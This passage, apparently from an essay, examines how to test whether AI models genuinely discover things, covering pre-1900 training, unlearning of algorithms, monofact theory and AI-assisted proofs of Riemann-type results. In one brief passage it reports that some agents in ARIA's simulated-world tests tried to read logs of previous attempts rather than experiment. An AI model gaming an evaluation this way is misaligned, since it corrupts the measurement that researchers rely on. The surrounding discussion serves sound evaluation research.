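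Prompts can give away much of the answer too. Hla gave the model Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a closed lift, who cannot tell gravity from acceleration. That idea led Einstein towards general relativity, so a model that receives it skips one of the hardest steps. Even a neutral description of the photoelectric effect is a hint, because physicists in 1900 had many unexplained observations and did not know which ones would overturn their theories.

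### How later knowledge gets in

A date-limited model is useful only if its training data contains nothing from after the cutoff, which is hard to ensure. Libraries sometimes record the wrong date for a document, and old books can have modern introductions or footnotes. Levine and colleagues built a filter that looked for anachronistic phrases, but an earlier 7-billion-parameter version of Talkie still learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal. The released version learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

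Because of scanning errors, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old texts learned only 30 percent as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Newer AI systems transcribe more accurately, but Levine and colleagues found that these systems sometimes insert modern facts.

Training a model to hold a conversation can also add modern knowledge. Levine and colleagues wrote their first set of example conversations from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias of the period. They then had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge Talkie's answers, and used conversations with Claude Opus 4.6 to polish them. They acknowledge that using Claude shapes Talkie's behaviour anachronistically.

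Hla had similar difficulties. According to his model card *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard version of his base model included some text from after 1900, so he trained a stricter one. He built his physics reasoning models on *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, whose additional physics texts run up to 1905, five years after Max Planck introduced the quantum of energy. Hla then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, to train models to reason about contradictions between nineteenth-century physics and observations such as the photoelectric effect. One of these, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, scored 0.58 on his physics test, and a later version did better. But if the rewards depend on knowing modern physics, they can also give the model hindsight.

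In *Introducing talkie* (2026), Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, hoped that Talkie's training text would also become public, since it is all out of copyright. Outsiders could then check a surprising answer against the text.

Researchers can avoid most leaks by inventing a world whose laws have never been published. Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and his colleagues gave an AI model simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. 张 reports that the model learned something about the systems but produced a different, incorrect law for each one. A model that had found Newton's law would have used it for every system, so the test can distinguish a general rule from a collection of local fits.

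Even this design can leak information. ARIA (2026), a British government research funder, asked AI agents to work out the hidden rules of simulated worlds by experimenting. In early runs, some agents tried to read the logs of previous attempts instead.

### Making a model forget an algorithm

Retraining a large model without a particular idea is very expensive. Unlearning is cheaper because it changes a finished model so that it no longer reveals the idea. In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) tried unlearning 20 famous algorithms, one at a time, on three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters.

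The researchers first trained the models to decline questions about the algorithm. Then they sampled several answers to each question and rewarded those that another model judged readable and free of information about the algorithm. They also trained on unrelated code and mathematics to preserve the models' other abilities. Afterwards, 90 to 96 percent of the models' answers, on average, revealed nothing about the forgotten algorithm.

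They then gave the model programming tasks whose time limits required an algorithm about as fast as the missing one. The model could run code, and after a failed submission a second copy of it explained what had gone wrong. The table gives the average percentage of attempts that succeeded.

| Model | No hint | General hint | Step-by-step hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 30.1% | 38.8% | 72.5% |
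| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 6.6% | 13.3% | 46.6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 35.2% | 40.5% | 73.2% |

Without hints, the models never recovered 9 of the 20 algorithms, including Volker Strassen's method for multiplying matrices with fewer multiplications. The two models that reason at length before answering almost always found Joseph Kadane's simple method for finding the run of consecutive numbers with the largest sum. Before unlearning, these two had solved almost all the tasks. Feedback after failures raised the success rate of Qwen3-4B-Thinking from 20.5 to 30.1 percent but did not help it find any additional algorithms.

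Zhao and colleagues treat the recovery rates as approximate upper limits on the models' ability to invent, because some of the supposedly forgotten knowledge probably remains. They trained the models to avoid questions about the algorithms but not to fail programming tasks that use them, so a model might still retain Kadane's method as a familiar piece of code. Qwen3-4B-Thinking retained Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm the most, still revealing it in 28 percent of its answers and "reinventing" it in 55.5 percent of its attempts.

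For Dijkstra's algorithm, the prompt also helped by specifying how the running time should grow with the size of the network. This revealed that a method of that speed existed, which Edsger Dijkstra did not know before he found one.

However, unlearning can make a model worse at reasoning, in which case the recovery rate would understate its ability. Gemma-4-12B's score on a 2025 mathematics competition fell from 82.2 percent to 45.6 percent after unlearning removed one of the algorithms, a method for reversing a text-compression step. The model never recovered that algorithm without hints, but the damage to its reasoning may explain the failure. The Qwen3-4B-Thinking models lost only about 4 points on average, so their failures are better evidence.

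In a simpler experiment, Zhao and colleagues left the models unchanged but stopped them from writing the words in an algorithm's name. The models included two larger ones, with 27 and 31 billion parameters. The success rate fell by 23 percentage points on average, which suggests that the models often solve such tasks by recalling a named method. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, also removes names but leaves the knowledge in place, rewriting landmark discoveries as puzzles without their technical terms. A model that solves such a puzzle may still be recognising a discovery it has read about.

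A perfect copy of Dijkstra's algorithm has a semantic novelty of about zero against the training data whether the model derived it or recalled it, so distance scores can't distinguish the two cases. Unlearning the algorithm before the test could in principle distinguish them, but only to the extent that it removes the knowledge.

### Splitting papers by training cutoff

Testing a model on papers published after its training cutoff requires no change to the model. *InquiTree* (Cui, 2026) turns 30 neuroscience papers into a kind of game. The agent receives a research question and proposes a topic to investigate, then an experiment. If its proposals resemble the paper's, it receives the paper's results and draws conclusions. After a wrong proposal it gets a hint, and the fourth hint gives the right step.

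Cui tested five models from 2025 on papers from before and after each model's knowledge cutoff. All except DeepSeek-R1 did worse on the later papers. Cui concludes that the models depend heavily on interpolation over familiar knowledge and extrapolate poorly.

The comparison suggests that memory inflated the scores on the older papers, which a distance score could not have revealed. The drop does not show that the model cannot extrapolate, though. Its performance on the later papers, where it has to work things out, is more informative. Those papers may also have been harder, and with only 30 papers, a few difficult ones could produce much of the gap. A fairer test would give the same papers to two similar models, one trained before the papers came out and one after.

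The cutoff dates are also uncertain. Cui's list gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a cutoff of 1 September 2025, the same month as its release. Companies can keep training a model on newer material without announcing it. A good but different line of research would also count as a mistake, because the agent gets credit only for steps that resemble the paper's.

### Facts that appear once

Each of these tests concerns particular discoveries. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) examines more generally whether the training data can show how many discoveries a model can make. Its answer depends on monofacts, facts that appear exactly once in the training data.

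The reasoning starts with a method that I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them are the only members of their species on the list. The Good–Turing estimate is that the next bird has a 20 percent chance of belonging to an unrecorded species. If many species have appeared only once, many more probably haven't appeared at all.

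In 2024, Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala applied this to language models. They imagined training documents that each state one true fact. If 20 percent of the documents state a fact that appears nowhere else, a new document has about a 20 percent chance of stating a fact the model has never seen. A well-calibrated model gives groups of statements about as much probability, on average, as they really have, so it should also produce unseen statements about 20 percent of the time. But nearly all the statements one could make up are false, and Kalai and Vempala assumed that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. Under that assumption, almost everything new that the model produces is a hallucination, meaning a false statement presented as fact.

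Uzunoglu and colleagues drop this assumption because scientists can often tell which unseen statements are plausible. They divide the unseen statements into a frontier of plausible candidates and a much larger group of arbitrary ones. A discovery is a frontier statement that turns out to be true. In 1986, the claim that fish oil helps people with Raynaud's syndrome was on the frontier, because the published facts made it plausible but did not establish whether it was true. A claim that a randomly chosen substance helps would have been arbitrary.

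Suppose each frontier statement has a probability γ of being true, given everything in the training data. Then the expected ratio of discoveries to hallucinations on the frontier is

γ / (1 − γ)

If the probability γ is 0.5, the model makes on average one hallucination for every discovery. At 0.9 it makes nine discoveries per hallucination, though these are safe and incremental. At 0.1 it makes nine hallucinations per discovery. Uzunoglu and colleagues call this ratio the exchange rate. In their full version, the probability can vary between statements from α to β, which gives a range for the ratio.

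A model also wastes some of its guesses on arbitrary statements. Let μ be the share of documents that state a monofact, and ρ the share of the model's unseen output that is arbitrary. Leaving out some small terms for sampling error, the expected share of output that consists of discoveries is at most

β × (μ + calibration error)

and at least

α × (1 − ρ) × (μ − calibration error)

For example, take a perfectly calibrated model with μ = 0.2, ρ = 0.4 and a probability of one half for every frontier statement.

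| Output | Share |
|---|---|
| Facts from the training data | 80% |
| Frontier statements that are true | 6% |
| Frontier statements that are false | 6% |
| Arbitrary statements, nearly all false | 8% |

The upper limit is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10 percent, which the model would reach if it never guessed arbitrarily. On the frontier it makes one hallucination per discovery, but across all its output it makes 14 for every 6 discoveries. If μ doubles to 0.4, both numbers double.

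A distance score would rate a true frontier statement and a false one as equally new. According to the theory, no such score can separate them, because the training data make both plausible and only further evidence can show which is true.

### Materials and DNA

Uzunoglu and colleagues tested the theory by varying the number of monofacts in the data they used for further training. In the materials experiment, two open models had to name a crystal's exact chemical formula from a list of elements, some desired properties, and a description of the crystal's shape that did not identify its atoms. The training examples came from a November 2024 copy of the Materials Project, a public database, and the test formulas first appeared in a September 2025 copy.

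A training example counted as a monofact if no other example used the same set of elements. The table gives the percentage of test formulas that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b found in 16 attempts.

| Monofacts in the training data | 0% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the crystal's shape | 21.3% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Without the crystal's shape | 13.9% | 15.3% | 20.6% |

Most of the gain came in the upper half of the range. The increase from 0 to 50 percent is small enough to be due to chance.

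In the genomics experiment, the models received a stretch of 200 DNA bases and had to propose one edit that would change its activity in three types of human cell by specified amounts. A training sequence counted as a monofact if it shared no more than 150 bases with any other. Here too, the models found more of the correct answers as the share of monofacts rose.

More monofacts usually also mean more different sets of elements, so Uzunoglu and colleagues ran a version with the number of sets fixed at 5,000, across 10,000 materials. With no monofacts, each set appeared twice. At 40 percent monofacts, 4,000 sets appeared once and the other 1,000 appeared six times each. Discoveries still increased with monofacts, which is good evidence that the effect is not just due to the number of different sets the model has seen.

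The effect disappeared when the model went through the same data three or five times in the final stage of training. Calibration got worse as monofacts increased, as the theory requires, and the model probably began to memorise individual examples. Monofacts from genomics also helped a little with materials, but only if the training data included materials as well.

The theory does not fully explain the main result. It predicts that more monofacts lead a model to produce more unseen statements, some true and some false. As predicted, discoveries and hallucinations both increased with test materials from the same 2024 copy of the database. With the new materials from 2025, 98 to 99 percent of the model's output was unseen at every level. That share could hardly increase, so discoveries rose because hallucinations fell. Uzunoglu and colleagues attribute this to the different mix of elements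 in the newer materials. A simpler explanation is that a model trained once on each of many sets of elements learns more general chemistry than one trained repeatedly on a few.

It is also unclear how many of the correct answers were real discoveries. A formula that entered the database in 2025 may have been in chemistry journals for decades, and the models had already been trained on a great deal of text before this training began. Knowing the elements also helps a lot, since the best-trained version of gpt-oss-20b found 13.9 percent of the formulas in 16 attempts with no other information. But the test is strict, because it would have counted a different material as wrong even if it met every requirement.

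Despite these doubts, the experiment can show which kind of training data led to more correct answers, because Uzunoglu and colleagues changed the data and kept the test the same. Scoring finished outputs cannot show this.

The exchange rate is also a limit only for a model that relies solely on its training data. If γ is one half and a laboratory can test every frontier statement, it can discard the false ones and keep only discoveries. In mathematics, a program that checks proofs can do the same with very little computation.

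## Mathematical proofs as a test case

A text can be very different from everything in print because it contains a new idea or because it is wrong, and most novelty scores don't distinguish the two cases. Mathematicians can check whether a proof is correct by writing it in Lean, a programming language whose small core program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results.

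Famous open problems are also useful because a model that solves one cannot have copied the proof from the literature. So many experts have searched for a solution that a published one would be known.

The kernel checks only the formal statement it receives, so people still have to confirm that this statement means what they intended. But it does reject a proof of that statement if a step is missing. In *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, Fukui (2026) describes trying to prove that no three-by-three magic square can consist of nine different square numbers. On a referee's advice, he formalized the argument in Lean. He had to state the last step as a separate claim, and he saw that his manuscript had never proved it.

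### Old tools, new connections

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that every nontrivial zero of the zeta function has a real part of 1/2. These zeros control how regularly the prime numbers are spread. If no zero has a real part above θ, the usual estimate of the number of primes up to *x* is wrong by at most about *x*^θ. For *x* = 10^24, that is 10^12 if θ is 1/2 and 10^21 if θ is 7/8. Until 2026, nobody could rule out zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 1.

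That autumn OpenAI's models proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. This result, a version of the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", was one of 377 that OpenAI announced on October 6. Number theorists have since analyzed the proof. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), mathematicians had long expected such a proof to need new concepts, but this one needed none. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology, whose techniques the proof uses, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

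The original proof used cubic Gauss sums, which are sums of complex numbers that record which remainders are cubes, and a number system built from √−3. In a follow-up, *Proof of Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using Q(i)*, Ji (2026) used fourth powers and a number system built from √−1 instead. This proof is shorter, but its bound of 599/600 is much weaker. Since the same strategy works in both cases, it does not depend on a special property of cubes.

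In May 2026, an AI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. *A Discovery by Accident?*, a blog commentary by vzocca, argues that every technique in the disproof was already known. The model's contribution was to combine them in a way nobody had tried, using number systems of a higher degree than usual. Like Swanson's link between fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome, the disproof was available to anyone who combined the right published work.

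### A chain of √*x* steps

On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude. It consisted of a four-page note and 17.4 million lines of Lean. Fukui reports that within a day dozens of people had rebuilt it, several independently written checkers had accepted it, and the organisations behind Lean and its main library had certified the statement and the proof.

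Alpöge started from a method that Sergei Stepanov devised in the late 1960s for a related problem, counting the solutions of an equation in a finite number system. The method is to construct a polynomial that has a zero at every solution, with each zero repeated many times. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution counts 20 times, there can be at most 50 solutions. The method uses derivatives to make the zeros repeat, and whole numbers have no obvious derivative, so it had not carried over to the primes.

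The new proof replaces the repeats with a chain of theta lifts. A theta lift turns a highly symmetric function on one space into one on another, and number theorists have used such lifts for decades. Claude suggested using a chain of about √*x* lifts for a sum over primes up to *x*.

The reason for √*x* is easiest to see in the written version by Baiying Liu (2026), in *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, which follows a shorter arrangement of the argument by a mathematician named Sernau. Let *R* measure how far a weighted sum over the primes exceeds its expected value. The proof estimates the size of one large determinant in two ways. In simplified form, the upper estimate is *A* − *mR* + *E* and the lower one is *A* − *E*, where *m* is the number of lifts and *E* is an error term. The lower estimate cannot exceed the upper one, so

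*R* ≤ 2*E*/*m*

With *m* close to √*x*, the excess shrinks almost as fast as 1/√*x*. For example, if *E* were 50 and *x* were a million, *R* could be at most 0.1. A zero with a real part above 1/2 would make the excess larger than this rate allows for some *x*, so there is no such zero.

Almost everything around this core was familiar. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) lists the main tools as theta lifts, Galois representations (which encode the symmetries of equations) and a type of bound from Iwasawa theory, all standard in number theory. Liu's version is about 700 pages long and uses only results from the existing literature and those it proves itself. The new parts are the long chain and the comparison of the two estimates.

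On November 29, within nine days of the method's release, Liu and a company called AxiomMath independently released proofs that extend it to a wider family of zeta functions. Such quick reuse by others is better evidence of a real idea than any score available on the day of release.

It is harder to say how much of the idea was Claude's. Alpöge chose the analogy with Stepanov's method, but *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes him as writing that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Hints in the 1911 test make it similarly hard to tell how much of an idea is the model's.

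### What the scores would make of them

The quasi-Riemann proof would probably count as conventional on journal-pair scores. One follow-up, *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026), cites the OpenAI papers next to work by Samuel Patterson, Tomio Kubota, Roger Heath-Brown and Maksym Radziwiłł. Most of this work appeared in venues that number theorists routinely cite together. The synthesis that surprised Dunn took place within one field, and journal-pair scores barely measure novelty of that kind.

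The same reference list would also affect the disruption index (*D*) of OpenAI's paper. If 60 papers have cited it after five years, 50 of them also cite at least one of its sources, and 200 others cite only the sources, then *D* is (10 − 50)/260, or −0.15, which would make the paper "consolidating". Alpöge's release has no bibliography, so if a database lists it without references, its score will be 1 after a single citation. The two proofs would then get very different scores for reasons unrelated to the mathematics.

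Semantic novelty would do worse. The abstract of Liu's paper states that every nontrivial zero of a certain kind of function has real part 1/2. Professionals and amateurs have posted abstracts with that claim for decades, and all the earlier proofs were wrong. In an embedding space, the first correct proof would be very close to the failed ones. A method that compares problems and approaches separately, such as ClaimNov, would have a better chance if its language model could follow the approach.

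For these proofs, counts of new word sequences depend mostly on length. Five days after the release, a rewrite proved the same theorems in 112,827 lines, about 150 times fewer than the original. Even the original length was partly arbitrary. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge first gave the length of the text version as over 250,000 pages, then admitted that this was a joke and that it was 60,000.

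| Measure | Quasi-Riemann paper | Alpöge's release |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual journal pairs | Probably conventional | No score |
| Disruption index | Probably negative | 1, if listed without references |
| Distance of the main claim from earlier texts | Small | Small |
| Solves a problem whose answer was withheld | Yes | Yes, with human guidance |

The last row describes the same kind of test as training a model only on old text, except that nobody had to remove anything from the training data, because the proof did not exist yet.

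### Erdős problems that were already solved

A problem listed as open may already have a published solution. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs a website cataloguing the problems, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had done a useful literature search, but the solutions it found were already in existing papers. Weil deleted his post.

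Google DeepMind researchers met the same problem in a larger trial, published in early 2026 as *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*. They ran their model on 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open. Of the answers that experts graded, 63 were technically correct, but only 13 of those addressed the question Erdős had meant to ask. The rest relied on loose wording in the problem statements. Five of the 13 seemed to be new, and the other eight already had solutions in the literature. The researchers also warned of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces a proof from its training data without anyone knowing the source.

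Old solutions turn up this often partly because they are easier to produce. A forgotten solution may be in the training data, and a problem that has one tends not to be very hard. Suppose a list contains 1,000 "open" problems, of which 100 have forgotten solutions. If a model solves 20 percent of those 100 and 1 percent of the other 900, it will produce 29 solutions, and 20 of them will be old, even though 90 percent of the problems were open.

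The risk therefore depends on how many people cared about the problem. Nobody could have overlooked a published proof of the Riemann hypothesis. For a question that Erdős posed in one 1960s paper and only three people worked on, the lack of a known solution is weak evidence that none exists. A Lean proof doesn't strengthen that evidence, because the kernel checks only whether the proof is correct.

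### Whether models can lay new foundations

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, argued in a March 2025 essay that language models are like excellent students, who answer questions well. But great scientists, he argued, challenge what they have been taught and ask questions that nobody else thought of or dared to ask. Zahavy makes the closely related claim that models cannot guess new premises the way Einstein did.

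Neither argument ruled out the proofs of 2026, because Bernhard Riemann posed the question and a proof from accepted axioms is a deduction. But Zahavy's division between deduction and guesswork describes a finished proof better than the search for one. No rule of inference leads from the axioms to a chain of √*x* theta lifts. Someone has to guess that such a chain might work, and in this case Claude guessed its length. Such guesses are part of what Zahavy thought models could not do, although guessing how to reach a known goal is still quite different from guessing the basic laws of physics.

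A common reply to Wolf and Zahavy is that most human discovery is recombination too. The history of mathematics partly supports this. André Weil proved an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis for curves in the 1940s, and rebuilt the foundations of algebraic geometry to do it. Stepanov's method later led to proofs of the same theorem that needed almost none of that machinery. A proof of the theorem is therefore not evidence that its author built new foundations. But Weil's foundations changed what later mathematicians could ask far more than Stepanov's method did.

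Others think the results have already settled the matter. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, compares the proof to AlphaGo's famous move against Lee Sedol and expects people to see it as the moment AI overtook humans in one of the hardest kinds of thinking. That may be right about proving theorems, but it does not show transformational creativity in Boden's sense or hyperpolation in Ord's. A fairer test of the sceptics would be whether a model can introduce a definition or question that mathematicians then adopt for problems unrelated to the original one. None of the accounts of these three results describes such a definition or question.

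Ord's 2024 suspicion is one of several older claims that the proofs have made out of date. Another is the lesson many people drew from Weil's deleted 2025 post, that a model's "solutions" to open problems are really search results. A third is the expectation that progress towards the Riemann hypothesis would require new concepts, which turned out to be wrong in October 2026.

A more recent doubt is easier to defend. Before the November proof, Claude had raised the share of zeta zeros known to have real part 1/2 to at least 67.2 percent. The Fields medallist James Maynard told Scientific American that none of the approaches behind such results had a pathway to the full Riemann hypothesis. The November proof used a different approach, so he may well have been right about those approaches. These results barely test Wolf's central claim, which is about asking questions, so it also stands for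 now.

### The attempts nobody sees

The 67.2 percent result is unusual because Anthropic described what had failed. Jarred Sumner, a staff member who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis itself. Claude generated 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner asked it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself. The copies ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed one another's work.

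Anthropic also published an account, based on complete logs, of a 54-hour session on the hypothesis. The coordinating model gave each copy a written brief and usually asked it to test its argument on a similar function for which the hypothesis is known to be false. If the argument also appears to prove the hypothesis for that function, it must contain a mistake. This is a good control, and it helps explain how a system can generate many ideas without being overwhelmed by bad ones.

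Few announcements include records of failed attempts. OpenAI's 377 results would represent a success rate of 75 percent if its models had tried 500 problems, but under 1 percent if they had tried 50,000. The difference hardly matters for mathematics, since a proof is equally good however many attempts came before it, but it matters a great deal for a claim about generalization. Comparing the models with people is also difficult because human failures are mostly unrecorded. Mathematicians have failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis for more than 160 years and have published very few of their attempts.

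Selection also affects which kinds of problems get solved, because the first ones solved will tend to be those that existing tools can reach. If AI proofs so far consist mostly of known ingredients, that could be because models cannot invent new ones, or because the problems that need new ones are still open.

### Solving problems as a proxy

On September 11, 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal published a declaration, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can solve major problems, but object that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. A solution to a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new insights and methods, because nobody could find one without them. If a company treats solutions as a benchmark and produces them in bulk, they become a less reliable sign.

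This complaint is about construct validity, and it applies to anyone who measures novelty by counting solved conjectures. The medallists also complain that companies rush to announce results before anyone has isolated the new ideas or cited the earlier work. Without those citations, readers cannot easily tell which parts are new, and any score based on references will be wrong.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, predicts in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that these objections will not age well. He points out that mathematicians already accept the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages that no single person can fully absorb. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further than the medallists and argue that a proof has to be intelligible to people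 and give them insight, so the AI "proofs" do not qualify. By that definition, an argument could become a proof when somebody explains it. Frank Calegari, the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage, writes in *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026) that proving a theorem and understanding it used to come together, but are now clearly two different things.

Number theorists came to understand much of the quasi-Riemann proof within weeks, and Liu's text proves the Riemann hypothesis in ordinary mathematical prose. Shorter accounts still leave out the hardest part. A 265-page guide by Michael Rubinstein assumes thirteen statements, and *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) derives the hypothesis in a few steps from an arithmetic bound that it does not prove. Until someone finds a short proof of that bound, it will be hard to say how new the central idea is. A simpler proof could show that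 the long chain of lifts is a new tool with many uses, or that it is a roundabout form of something number theorists already had.
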